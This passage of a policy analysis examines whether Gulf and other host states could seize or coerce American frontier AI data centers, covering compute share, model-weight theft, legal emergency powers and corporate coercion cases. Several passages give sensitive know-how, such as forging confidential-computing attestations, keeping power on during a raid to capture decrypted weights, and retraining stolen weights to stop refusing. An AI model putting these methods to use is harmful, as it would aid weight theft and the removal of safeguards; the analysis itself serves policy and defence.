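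Meta divided a training job into groups of chips so that the others could continue while one group restarted. This raised useful training time to 80 percent, but Meta had to write its own communication software, and the seized campus might have nobody who could do the same. Some network faults are easier to handle. *R2CC* (2025) describes tests on four servers in which software routed data around a broken network card. Losing one card slowed training by less than 1.1 percent and answering queries by less than 3 percent.

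Answering queries rarely requires as many chips at once as training does. The operator runs many separate copies of a model, each of which can often fit in a single rack. If that rack failed, the campus would lose about 0.02 percent of its capacity, and the other racks would serve its users. Reflection AI handled most faults of this kind by moving the work to healthy machines while the rest of the job continued. Lower power would also do less harm here than in training, because producing text depends heavily on the chips' memory speed.

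Smaller training jobs would still be possible. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips, and only three interruptions in a 54-day period needed much human intervention. The campus would have enough chips for about 20 such jobs at the start and 16 after three years at the higher failure rate. But Meta's automation had taken years to build, and it couldn't handle some faults. In a later job with 32,000 chips, seven faulty servers caused 37 interruptions by producing wrong numbers, and engineers took between several hours and several days to find the cause each time. Less experienced staff might not notice such an error until it had ruined weeks of training.

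## What a state would gain by seizing a frontier AI data center

A host state could probably keep most of a seized campus running for several years, even without the campus's suppliers. It might want the computing power, the model weights stored there or the data that customers have sent, or it might only want to stop others from using the site. The state would need a large, skilled team to train a new model, but it could shut everyone out by turning off a single switch at a substation.

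### How much computing power a gigawatt holds

Counting chips is misleading because newer ones are much faster. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. These peak speeds are theoretical, and actual speeds vary.

Stargate UAE had no chips running in mid-November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Epoch expected the first 200 megawatts to start up in December with 253,000 H100-equivalents, and the full gigawatt to hold about 2.02 million by January 2028. That is about eight times the computing capacity for five times the power, presumably because later buildings will get faster chips. The projections are rough because the latest detailed satellite image was a year old.

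A one-gigawatt data center with 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s. This estimate is based on Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which describes a 946-megawatt site in Memphis with the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s. A one-gigawatt site would have been the second-largest in the world by power capacity in November 2026, behind Amazon's 1,037-megawatt New Carlisle campus in Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

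The world total is less certain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts all AI chips sold through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Multiplying the two gives about 52 million for the end of 2026. If the total then grows about 2.5-fold a year, it would reach around 130 million by January 2028.

| | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
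|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, December 2026 | 253,000 | 0.5% |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1.11 million | 2.1% |
| 1 gigawatt of 2026 chips, late 2026 | 1.2 million | 2.3% |
| Stargate UAE, projected for January 2028 | 2.02 million | 1.5% |
| Meta's Hyperion, projected for January 2028 | 3.7 million | 2.8% |

Few organizations have more than two percent of the world's supply. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and used them both to serve hundreds of millions of people and to develop new models. A government with a working one-gigawatt data center would have about 70 percent as much computing power as OpenAI had then.

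### What the host could train and run

To use this computing power, the host needs working machines, electricity, software and engineers. It also needs a model.

The time a training run takes is the number of operations it needs, C, divided by the cluster's peak speed, P, and the fraction of that speed it achieves, u:

T = C / (P × u)

The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. A gigawatt of 2026 chips has a peak speed of about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. Training often uses slower, more precise arithmetic, and chips spend time waiting for one another, so suppose a job achieves a fifth of that peak. The run would then take about 12 days.

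That assumes every chip works on the same job, but constant failures would prevent this on a seized campus. A more realistic job, using a twentieth of the campus, would take eight months. The host would also need the training data and the knowledge of how to build such a model, which it would not get by seizing the data center.

Most governments would do better to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and train it further on their own documents. In October 2026 the best one for cybersecurity work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. The campus could run almost 5,000 copies of a large model, one per rack, with each copy answering many users at once. That is probably more than enough for a small country's army, police and ministries.

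### How fast the campus's share falls

If world capacity doubles every D months, a campus that starts with a share s₀ of the world total has this share after t months, even if nothing breaks:

s(t) = s₀ × 2^(−t/D)

Epoch AI finds that the chip capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The total stock's 2.6-fold growth in a year implies almost the same doubling time (12 × ln 2 / ln 2.6, or 8.7 months), so nine months is a reasonable value for D.

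If world capacity doubles every nine months, a campus that starts with 2.3 percent of it would have 0.9 percent after one year, 0.4 percent after two and 0.14 percent after three, a sixteenth of its original share. Losing 9 percent of its chips a year would bring the final figure down to 0.11 percent, so growth elsewhere matters far more than breakdowns. If world growth slowed and capacity doubled every 18 months, the campus would still lose three quarters of its share in three years.

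The campus's share of the world's computing power matters if the government wants to compete with American AI companies, but not if it wants to translate intercepted phone calls. Apart from breakdowns, the campus would do as many calculations in its third year as in its first, and better methods would let it accomplish more with them. *Global Compute and National Security*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, after three years the same chips could train a model that would take 23 times as much computing with today's methods. The host would have to keep up with the new methods, though, and its rivals would have them too.

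### When model weights are exposed

To steal a model's weights, the host state needs a readable copy on site and enough time to extract it. A developer normally encrypts the weights on storage drives and can keep the key on a server in another country. But chips cannot in practice run a large model while its weights are encrypted, so each machine fetches the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into memory. They stay readable there as long as the model is answering queries.

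Ordinary memory loses its contents soon after the power is cut. If soldiers began a raid by cutting the electricity, they would probably destroy the unencrypted copies of the model weights they had come for and be left with encrypted drives. A government with better technical advice would keep the power on and cut the network cables, so that the developer could not erase anything remotely.

A campus used to answer queries may hold thousands of identical copies of one model, but a state needs to take only one. It would gain more from seizing a campus used to train models, which usually holds the training code and data as well as saved copies of the unfinished model. A government could use these together to learn how to make the next model, which it would not learn from finished weights alone.

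### What encryption in memory protects

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that hide data in use from whoever administers the machine. The processor starts in a protected mode and produces an attestation, a statement of the machine's hardware and software signed with a secret key installed at the factory. The developer's server checks the attestation and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights. From then on, the main processor encrypts what it writes to its memory, so administrators can see only scrambled data.

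This would be useful in Abu Dhabi, where a company such as Core42 could run an American model without its staff being able to read the weights. It also protects against other tenants and against hackers who have taken over the operating system.

Confidential computing protects much less well against the owner of the building, who can open the machines. Processor makers generally do not promise security against someone who tampers with the hardware. In 2025, academic researchers put a cheap device between processors and their memory and extracted the secret keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the developer's server will send it the weights. AI chips are harder to tap because their fast memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor, but on Nvidia's H100 that memory is not encrypted.

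Forged attestations work only while the developer still trusts the site. After an open seizure, the developer would stop sending keys, and the host state could attack only machines that were already running. Secret tampering while the American company was still in charge would therefore be more dangerous than an open seizure.

Developers can reduce what a raid would capture by programming machines to erase their memory after, say, ten minutes without contact from home. But a fishing boat that cut an undersea cable could then shut down the whole campus.

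### Keeping the newest models at home

The surest way to protect a model's weights from seizure is to keep them out of the host country. CNAS recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and giving other partners less powerful computing.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones gives a rough idea of what stolen weights are worth. If the site holds only closed models more than about half a year old, a thief gets little beyond what anyone can download for free, at least in cybersecurity. The newest public model would give the thief a lead of about half a year, and an unreleased model would give a longer one, but the lead disappears as open models improve. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also notes that a model on a local data center falls behind without updates from its developer.

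The thief could still do a great deal of damage in half a year with a model that is good at hacking, and the developer could never get the copy back. The thief could also train the model to stop refusing requests.

A developer can keep its best models at home and still offer them to many customers abroad. Most uses of AI do not require a nearby data center, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so people in the Gulf could send their hardest questions to machines in the United States. This would not work for customers whose laws require them to process data locally.

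### Customers' data

A host state can read customers' data if the site stores it and the state can get the encryption keys, or if the state can observe the data while the machines process it. Some customers keep their own keys, which protects stored files but not a document that a model is processing. If the operator deletes conversations immediately, the state will find little conversation data in storage.

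The host state already has access to much of its own citizens' data, so it would be more interested in foreign customers' data. Data centers in the Gulf could serve Europe, Africa and the rest of the Middle East. An intelligence service could value prompts from a foreign ministry or an oil company more than the hardware that processed them.

Open seizure is a poor way to get this information, however, because foreign customers would stop sending data within hours and the government would have only what was already stored. Coerced access would keep new data coming for years, so a government that mainly wanted data would have good reason to leave the operator in charge.

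### Leverage from switching the campus off

A host state can deny others the use of the campus without engineers. Threatening to do so works only if the customers cannot easily move elsewhere and believe the state will carry out the threat.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country or group of countries with even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power could do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline. They compare this to OPEC's power over oil. A one-gigawatt campus would just about qualify in late 2026, with 2.3 percent of the world's computing power.

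The comparison with oil is partly discouraging for the host, because other producers soon replaced the oil that Iran stopped selling in 1951, and AI chips would take much less time to replace. Going by the estimates above, companies sold about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so a gigawatt campus holds about two weeks' worth of sales. Google's chips alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI.

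Most of those new chips already have buyers, so a sudden shutdown would still do harm, mainly to the company that had planned around the campus. In Abu Dhabi, that company is OpenAI, which might have to ration its services or delay a new model. Hospitals and government offices that must keep their data in the region would also have few alternatives.

Carrying out the threat would cost the host money too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips can bring in nearly $200 million a month at current prices. A one-gigawatt site would bring in nearly $2 billion a month, and some of that would go to local companies as rent, electricity payments and profits.

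### What the host could simply buy

Renting a gigawatt for a year would cost about $24 billion at those prices. Epoch AI estimates that building a site the size of Colossus 2 costs about $36 billion. Those are large sums even for a rich state, but a state that pays also gets working software, repairs and the chance to order newer chips the following year. A state that seized a data center would probably lose its future supplies and might have its assets abroad frozen.

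The UAE has especially little to gain from taking hardware. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, and OpenAI is the user. If so, a seizure would give the government OpenAI's computing time rather than new machines. UAE government agencies can also import American chips without a license under the July 2026 rule. The country had already received a delivery of the latest chips that spring, according to Hussain's *UAE ditches oil for AI to build Global South tech ‘bridge’*.

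Seizure makes more sense when a government wants something nobody will sell it. American developers do not normally sell the weights of their best models. They might also refuse to let a government use their models to choose bombing targets or track dissidents. A state already under sanctions would have less to lose, as Russia did when it kept the leased planes.

### If China got the chips or the access

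A gigawatt campus would be worth more to China than to most host states, because China has the engineers, repair shops and AI companies to use it. About 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to China, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that share also applies to the current total, China has around 5 million H100-equivalents, and one campus would increase that by almost a quarter.

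China's own chips are so far a weak substitute for Nvidia's. Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*). At that ratio, a gigawatt of Huawei chips would provide about two fifths as much computing power as a gigawatt of Nvidia chips. Even so, Z.ai has finished a 1-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and switched part of it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*.

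The host could ship the hardware to China or rent out access. Shipping would be conspicuous. Epoch AI found signs in trade data of a little over $3 billion worth of smuggling through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, and a gigawatt site's equipment would be worth far more. Renting is much easier and may not require a seizure. According to Epoch AI, American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, subject to restrictions on certain uses and to sanctions lists.

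The UAE is one of China's major trading partners, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025) points out. The July rule freed G42 from its license conditions, so the company could probably serve many ordinary Chinese customers legally. A seizure would mainly add customers that American law forbids, such as the Chinese military.

### Whether a one-time haul could be decisive

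CNAS argues that computing power is a decisive asset. The country with the most can train the best models, run them at the largest scale and do the experiments that lead to better methods. Each advantage strengthens the others, so rivals find it increasingly hard to catch up.

This argument concerns a country's whole supply of computing power, and it doesn't transfer well to one seized campus. That cycle would work against a government with 2 percent of the world's capacity and no new chips. By the calculation above, a seized campus would lose more than half of its share of the world's capacity in the first year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that hosting computing power gives a country influence, but that the country would still depend on foreign suppliers for hardware.

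The case for seizure is much stronger if the important period is short. After six months, the campus would still have 63 percent of its original share. If AI systems could by then do most AI research themselves, a government might use the seized chips to find better methods quickly, without waiting for new hardware. Aschenbrenner worried about this kind of situation.

But the government would need a model good enough to do that research. An open-weight model that lags the frontier by half a year would leave it that far behind the American companies, which would also have far more chips. Stolen frontier weights would give it a model as good as theirs. The chips and the weights are therefore worth much more together than separately, so a developer that keeps its newest model at home also makes the chips abroad less tempting to seize.

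## Legal powers of host states and pressure short of seizure

A government that wants computing time or customers' data from an AI campus may not need to seize anything. Most states have laws that let officials use private property in an emergency or order technology companies to help them. Officials can also put pressure on a company through its staff, permits or bank account, as governments did with BlackBerry, Google, Apple and the mining company Barrick.

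### What UAE law allows

*The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*, as published on the government's UAE Legislation portal, protects private property. The state can take it only in the public interest, under a law and for "equitable consideration", and can confiscate it only after a court judgment. People whose rights are violated can complain to the authorities, including the courts.

The emirate of Dubai has had its own expropriation law since 2022. A committee reviews each request and assesses compensation, but the ruler's orders override it, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Mohammed issues law on expropriating property for public use in Dubai*. The law also covers free zones, districts where foreigners can own companies outright, as The National's *Sheikh Mohammed issues new law on expropriation of property for public use* (2022) reported. The law does not apply in Abu Dhabi, but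 its coverage of free zones suggests that locating a data center in one would offer little protection.

The UAE government has its broadest powers under martial law, which is governed by *Federal Law No. (11) of 2009 Concerning Martial Laws* (2009). The president proposes martial law, and the Cabinet and the rulers of the emirates must approve it. The grounds include war, armed aggression, disasters, turmoil abroad that could spread, and a need to secure supplies for the armed forces. Iran's attacks in 2026 would seem to qualify. The government can impose martial law for up to six months at a time and can renew it.

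The decree names a civilian or military executive authority that can temporarily seize any "facility, institution, company, store, building, or movable item". That covers a data center and the chips inside it. The owner is entitled to "appropriate compensation". The authority can also assign people to tasks for pay, and it can expel or detain foreigners it considers a threat. It could therefore order an American engineer to keep a cluster running, and it could deport the engineer's manager. Anyone who disobeys risks up to two years in prison.

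The special courts that operate under martial law do not accept civil claims, and nobody can appeal their judgments. An owner would presumably have to seek compensation in the ordinary courts, but the executive authority can suspend laws while martial law lasts.

A separate mobilization law, also from 2009, lets the state confiscate property and factories for "fair compensation" if the country comes under attack, according to Habboush's *If the UAE came under attack*. The government can also use the law during internal unrest. A security council headed by the president enforces many of the law's provisions and can name hostile countries, whose citizens could then face house arrest and frozen assets.

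Without an emergency, the government can use telecommunications law. *Federal Decree-Law No. (3) of 2003 Regulating Telecommunications* (UAE Legislation, 2003) allows the regulator's board to issue instructions on national security grounds if the Cabinet approves. It can suspend licenses and fine a licensee up to 10 million dirhams ($2.7 million) per violation. A company that is refused a license cannot appeal. These rules apply mainly to phone and internet companies and may not cover a data center itself, but the campus needs those companies' cables to reach its customers.

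The same law makes it a crime to listen to phone calls without a court's permission, but under martial law the executive authority can censor internet communications on its own orders. Outsiders know little about how officials get data in practice. Ranking Digital Rights, a research group that grades companies on privacy, found in 2017 that the state-controlled operator Etisalat disclosed nothing about how it handled government requests for user data.

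### What Saudi law allows

Saudi Arabia's Basic Law, which serves as its constitution, similarly protects property. The state can take property only in the public interest and for fair compensation, and general confiscation is illegal, according to Aceris Law's *Saudi Arabia Basic Law of Governance* (2021). But the government can temporarily suspend the law's provisions in a war or state of emergency, according to UN Women's *Constitution of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia 1992, as amended to 2013*, and the king can take urgent measures against an imminent danger.

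A new Saudi expropriation law took effect in January 2026. It defines public interest to include national security and defense works and any project that the Council of Ministers names, according to Anani and Alwazani's *Saudi Arabia's 2025 Expropriation Law*. The agency that wants a property applies to the State Properties General Authority, a committee reviews the request, and the authority's governor decides within 60 days. The state may use the law only if no state-owned property would serve the purpose, according to Argaam's *Details of Real Estate Expropriation for Public Benefit Law* (2025). The government could easily meet that condition if it wanted one of the country's few large AI clusters.

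The law also allows the state to take temporary possession of real estate for three years, renewable once. The owner then gets the property back, but most AI chips stay useful for less than six years.

For temporary possession, the state owes damages and the property's rental value plus 20 percent. The amount depends on whether the property includes the computers as well as the land and building. If the land and building would rent for $100 million a year, the state would owe $120 million. The computing power of a one-gigawatt site would rent for about $24 billion. Since the law covers real estate, the state would have a good argument for paying the smaller sum, and the owner would have to claim the rest as damages.

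Saudi administrative courts can review many government decisions, but not "acts of sovereignty", a category that could include a decision made for national security.

Data center operators must also register with the Saudi telecommunications regulator, according to *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (Hajjaji, 2025). The *Law of Telecommunications and Information Technology* (Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, 2022) lets the regulator suspend or cancel a company's registration if the company does not fix a violation in reasonable time. The regulator must also approve significant changes in ownership and can object to new senior managers, so an American company might be unable to replace a local executive who had grown too close to the government.

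When the regulator suspends or cancels a license, it must act to keep the service running. If it treated a data center the same way, a violation left uncorrected could lead to a local company operating the site. Governments elsewhere in the Gulf have similar powers. The Global Network Initiative (2018) thought it feasible that Qatari officials could take control of Vodafone's network under the telecommunications law, without judicial oversight.

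### India and the United Kingdom

Democracies have many of the same powers. India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 lets the government take temporary possession of a telecommunications network in a public emergency. Under India's Information Technology Act, officials can order whoever is in charge of a computer to give them access and help decrypt data, and refusing is punishable by up to seven years in prison. A senior official approves these orders and a committee of officials reviews them, so no judge is involved beforehand. A company can go to court afterward, but doing so is risky. When Twitter challenged orders to block accounts and posts, the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in 2023 and fined the company 5 million rupees (about $60,000).

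In the United Kingdom, emergency regulations can allow the government to requisition property with or without compensation. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and courts can review them.

British ministers can also send technology companies secret orders under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016. A "technical capability notice" requires a company to be able to provide data when officials have a warrant, which can mean removing encryption the company applied. A senior judge must approve the notice. The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists. It can ask for a review, but under a 2024 amendment it cannot make changes during the review that would reduce the government's access.

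In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, including those of users in other countries. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption in Britain instead of weakening it everywhere, and took the government to a tribunal, which refused to keep the basic facts of the case secret. In August, US Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard said Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October news outlets reported a new order limited to British users.

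A company is more likely to get an independent judge to review an order in Britain or India than in the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. But a British judge approved the order to Apple, and publicity and American pressure seem to have done more than judicial review to stop it.

### BlackBerry's deals with three governments

In 2010 many business people and officials used BlackBerry phones because the messages were hard to intercept. The phones' Canadian maker, Research In Motion (RIM), encrypted the messages and sent them through its own servers abroad. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and India wanted their security services to be able to read the messages.

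The UAE had apparently tried to do this secretly. In 2009 Etisalat sent its BlackBerry customers an "upgrade" that RIM said was surveillance software. Users noticed it because it drained their batteries.

On August 1, 2010, the UAE's regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry email, messaging and web browsing on October 11. About 500,000 people in the country used the phones. Saudi Arabia ordered its mobile operators to cut off BlackBerry messaging that same week, and India threatened a ban starting at the end of August.

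RIM answered that it had no master key for corporate email because each customer created its own keys. It also said it would not make special deals with individual countries. It had more room to negotiate over consumer messages, which lacked this protection.

None of the three governments carried out a lasting ban. Within days, Saudi Arabia let the service continue, amid reports that RIM would put a server in the kingdom. The UAE announced three days before its deadline that BlackBerry services now complied with its rules, but neither it nor RIM explained what had changed. India kept extending its deadline while RIM offered partial solutions. By 2013, according to Indian press reports, the government could intercept consumer messages but still not corporate email.

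RIM could refuse to hand over its corporate customers' encryption keys because it did not have them. An AI company whose customers keep their own keys could give the same reason for not decrypting stored files, but not for withholding the questions people ask a model.

### The Russian election app

Before Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny released an app that recommended the candidates most likely to beat the ruling party. Russia had banned Navalny's organizations as extremist. Its internet regulator demanded that Google and Apple remove the app, but the companies did not comply at first.

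The Washington Post later reported that Google and Apple changed their minds after Russian agents threatened their representatives in Moscow. Agents went to the home of Google's top executive in the city and told her to have the app removed within 24 hours or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel, but the same agents came to her room. Apple's main representative in Moscow had a similar experience. Both companies removed the app on September 17, the first day of voting.

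The people who removed the app probably did not work in Moscow. Even if Google and Apple had designed their systems so that nobody in Russia could control the app stores, the threat would have worked just as well, because it was aimed at executives in California who cared about a colleague. Russia had also just passed a law requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices, which would give it more employees to threaten.

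### Barrick's gold mine in Mali

Barrick, a Canadian company, owned 80 percent of Loulo-Gounkoto, one of Africa's largest gold mines, and the Malian state owned the rest. In 2023 Mali's military government adopted a mining code that increased the state's share of the profits. The government wanted Barrick to accept the code and pay the hundreds of millions of dollars it said the company owed in back taxes.

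Mali increased the pressure in stages. In November 2024 it detained four Barrick employees, and soon afterward issued an arrest warrant for the company's chief executive. It blocked the mine's gold exports and, in January 2025, removed about three tonnes of gold by helicopter. In June a court in Bamako put the mine under a provisional administrator for six months. Like Russia's temporary management, the order took away the owner's control but not its shares.

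Barrick denied the charges and began arbitration against Mali. It also suspended operations after the government seized the gold, so Mali lost revenue from the mine while gold prices were at record highs.

The two sides settled in November 2025. Mali agreed to drop the charges, release the employees and return control of the mine. Barrick agreed to end the arbitration and, according to Reuters, to pay 244 billion CFA francs (about $430 million). It kept its 80 percent stake but accepted the new code.

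Google gave in to the threat of arrest within hours, while Barrick held out for a year with four employees in jail, probably because Google only had to remove an app. Barrick was fighting over hundreds of millions of dollars and the future terms of one of its best mines. A host state would probably succeed more often by making small demands of an AI company than by demanding model weights.

### Levers over an AI campus

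A host state could use most of Mali's and Russia's tactics against an AI campus, and some other tactics would be easier to pass off as routine.

| Lever | How officials could use it | Drawback for the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Ration electricity or raise its price | Customers notice outages at once |
| Water | Limit supplies for cooling | Little effect on sealed cooling systems |
| Permits | Delay the next phase, or find violations | Slows the host's own project |
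| Visas | Refuse to renew foreign engineers' visas | Loses skills the site needs |
| Taxes and fines | Claim back taxes and freeze accounts | Slow, and may discourage other investors |
| Arrest of staff | Detain managers or stop them from leaving | Likely to anger the home state |

Permits may be the most useful of these for a government that wants to avoid attention. Hajjaji notes that most data centers in the region are on land the company has long-term rights to use but does not own, so there are agreements to renew and register. State partners may also have a right to approve major operating decisions. A company that employs too few local citizens can face fines, exclusion from public contracts and sometimes suspension of its business license.

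Taxes would also give the UAE some leverage. It introduced a 9 percent corporate tax in 2023 and has no comprehensive tax treaty with the US. Such treaties usually let the two governments negotiate over a disputed tax bill, so an American company in Abu Dhabi would have one less way to get help from the US government.

At Stargate UAE, the government would need these means of pressure mainly against the American companies, since it already has great influence over G42. The company least able to resist might be one with many local employees and little business elsewhere. A small contractor that maintains the cooling system, for example, could not threaten to cancel future projects as OpenAI and Microsoft could.

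### What a host state could demand

Priority use would probably be the easiest concession for a host state to get. During a war, an official might ask the operator to run a defense ministry's jobs first. The operator could present this as an ordinary sale to a government customer, and other users might notice only that their own jobs took longer.

A demand for user data would be more damaging. An intelligence service might want to see what a dissident or a foreign diplomat asks a model, or to get copies of the documents they upload.

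The host could also ask for looser safeguards. If a model refuses to help identify people who attended a protest, the government might ask for an account on which the model complies, or ask that it stop giving the public information about the protest. Local staff usually could not make either change, because the developer controls the model from abroad. But as the Moscow case shows, the government could detain a local manager until someone in California made the change.

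Finally, the host could demand secrecy, for example by ordering the company to conceal its other concessions or not to report a security breach. The company would lose almost nothing by obeying, and it would avoid having to explain the concessions to its customers.

### How the home state could find out

In the Apple case, Gabbard told members of Congress that neither Apple nor Britain, a close ally, had informed her of the British demand before the press reported it. A government that shares less intelligence with the United States would probably be even less likely to tell it about such a demand.

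Richardson and colleagues point out that the United States and China have both passed laws requiring their companies to provide data wherever it is stored. The US government could therefore demand the records an American operator keeps in Abu Dhabi. But it would first need a reason to ask, and the employee who has the information might be in a country where disclosing it is a crime.

Technical checks could detect some concessions. American officials could open ordinary accounts in the Gulf and send the same few hundred requests that the model is supposed to refuse to the copy there and to the copy in Virginia. If the Gulf copy refused much less often, someone had probably changed it. This test would not detect a special account that gave an intelligence service a changed model, because ordinary accounts would still use the normal version.

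The operator's headquarters could also compare the campus's electricity use with the computing time it bills to customers, but a small diversion would be hard to detect. On a campus with 350,000 chips, 1 percent of them could run nearly 50 copies of a large model. Thousands of chips might fail in an ordinary month, so a dishonest manager could list the diverted chips as awaiting repair. Inspectors would have to check that chips listed this way were really switched off.

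Employees are a more likely source. Someone has to create the special account or move the ministry's jobs up the queue, and that person may tell a colleague abroad. American staff who rotate home every few months could report this more safely than local staff, whose families remain within reach of the police.

Washington could also require companies to report foreign demands confidentially, which would partly replace the license terms it gave up in July 2026. A rule could require a senior executive to certify every year that the company had disclosed all such demands. The executive would risk prosecution at home for hiding one, and the company could truthfully tell the host government that it was unable to promise to keep a demand secret.

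## War, coups and succession as triggers for seizure

The UAE government has emergency powers for wars like the one in 2026, when Iran damaged American data centers in the country and threatened the Abu Dhabi campus. There is no public sign that the government took anything from the American companies.

### The 2026 attacks on data centers

The war began in February with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces, and on March 1 its drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE and landed close to a third in Bahrain. According to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire, and confirmed the drone strikes a day later. Fortune (2026) reported that water from the firefighting added to the damage. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that banks, ride-hailing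 apps and payment services across the Gulf had trouble for more than 24 hours.

Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain services again later in March, according to W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). Another strike came one day after Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.

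On April 3 a Revolutionary Guard general published a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE. He said Iran would strike the site if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, so the site's safety depended on a decision that neither the UAE nor OpenAI controlled. The campus's location had not been public, but two people told Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted, according to The Straits Times.

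After fighting resumed in the summer, the Revolutionary Guard said on July 21 that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main infrastructure in Bahrain. It called the site the "digital eye" of the US military command for the region, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026). Just Security reports the hit as fact, but Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) says nobody could independently verify the claim, and W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on Amazon's status page. Amazon's services there were already down, so outages could not show whether the missiles had hit.

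On September 15, Amazon said that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had recovered by moving to other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach. Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for reopening.

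Iran's attacks made computing power unavailable but did not give Iran any, so they are better evidence about the pressure a war puts on a host state than about seizure.

### Spreading out the campus

In September, sources told Reuters that the UAE was considering building some of its planned data centers underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains, besides spreading the later phases across the country. Three of the sources said the new design included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it was continually reviewing the details.

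Several sites would be harder than one for Iran to destroy and for the host to seize all at once, but an American operator would have to guard and monitor each of them. A small site in the mountains might have few American employees. If Emirati troops operated the air defenses, the host state would have soldiers at the site before any dispute began.

The war has also made future investment less attractive. Just Security calculates that a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of capital spending a year would together probably push returns in the UAE below those in the United States. For a $36 billion site, the insurance would cost $180 million a year. If American companies responded by canceling later phases, the UAE would have less to lose by interfering with the first phase.

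### How war could change what a host wants

The simplest route from war to seizure is requisition. An army under attack needs computing power to analyze satellite images and track drones, while enemy strikes reduce the supply. The defense ministry first rents time on the surviving machines. If other customers have reserved them all, it orders the operator to free some for military use. It would probably need only a small part of a gigawatt campus, and it would want the American engineers to stay.

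The UAE apparently did not requisition foreign-operated computing power during the 2026 war, but the war was a weak test of whether it would. Stargate UAE had no running chips as late as mid-November, so there was nothing on the campus to requisition. The UAE could also get computing power from G42 without an emergency order. A government fighting a similar war in 2029 with a finished campus would have running chips to requisition, and they would be full of American customers' work.

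A host could also change sides. Gulf sources, diplomats and analysts told Reuters in June that the war had "deeply shaken" confidence in American protection (Nakhoul, 2026, *Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war*). By August, two major diplomatic efforts had paused the fighting without a lasting agreement (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff*). *The US will remain central to Gulf and Arab security* (Salem, 2026) proposes responding with more partners and more diplomacy, while keeping the United States central.

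A Gulf state under Iranian missile attack might try to become more neutral, though it is unlikely to join Iran. Shaimaa Al-Mursi, a specialist on Iran, told The New Arab that Gulf states might require civilian clouds completely separate from American military networks, so that Iran would have less reason to attack them. An American operator would then have to move any military work elsewhere. The host might want inspectors to confirm this, and the inspectors would need to see which customers were using the machines and perhaps what they were running.

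So far the UAE has moved closer to Washington. Just Security interprets the July export rule as partly a reward for the UAE's vocal support in the war. But the UAE could still be making preparations in case the United States leaves.

Third, the host could use the campus to demand protection. Brookings warns that concentrating important AI infrastructure abroad could lead the United States to make more commitments to defend it. A Gulf government could say that it cannot guarantee electricity or priority for American customers unless Washington sends more interceptors. This would be coercion even if the government needed the interceptors.

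Washington might not have enough interceptors to send. AGSI's *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary* cites estimates that the war used half to two-thirds of American stocks of certain interceptors, which could take at least five years to replace. It also cites a Reuters count of at least 135 attacks on 84 critical infrastructure sites in the Gulf. An interceptor assigned to a data center couldn't protect a base, a desalination plant or a city, and a host that had to choose would probably protect its drinking water first.

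### Niger after the 2023 coup

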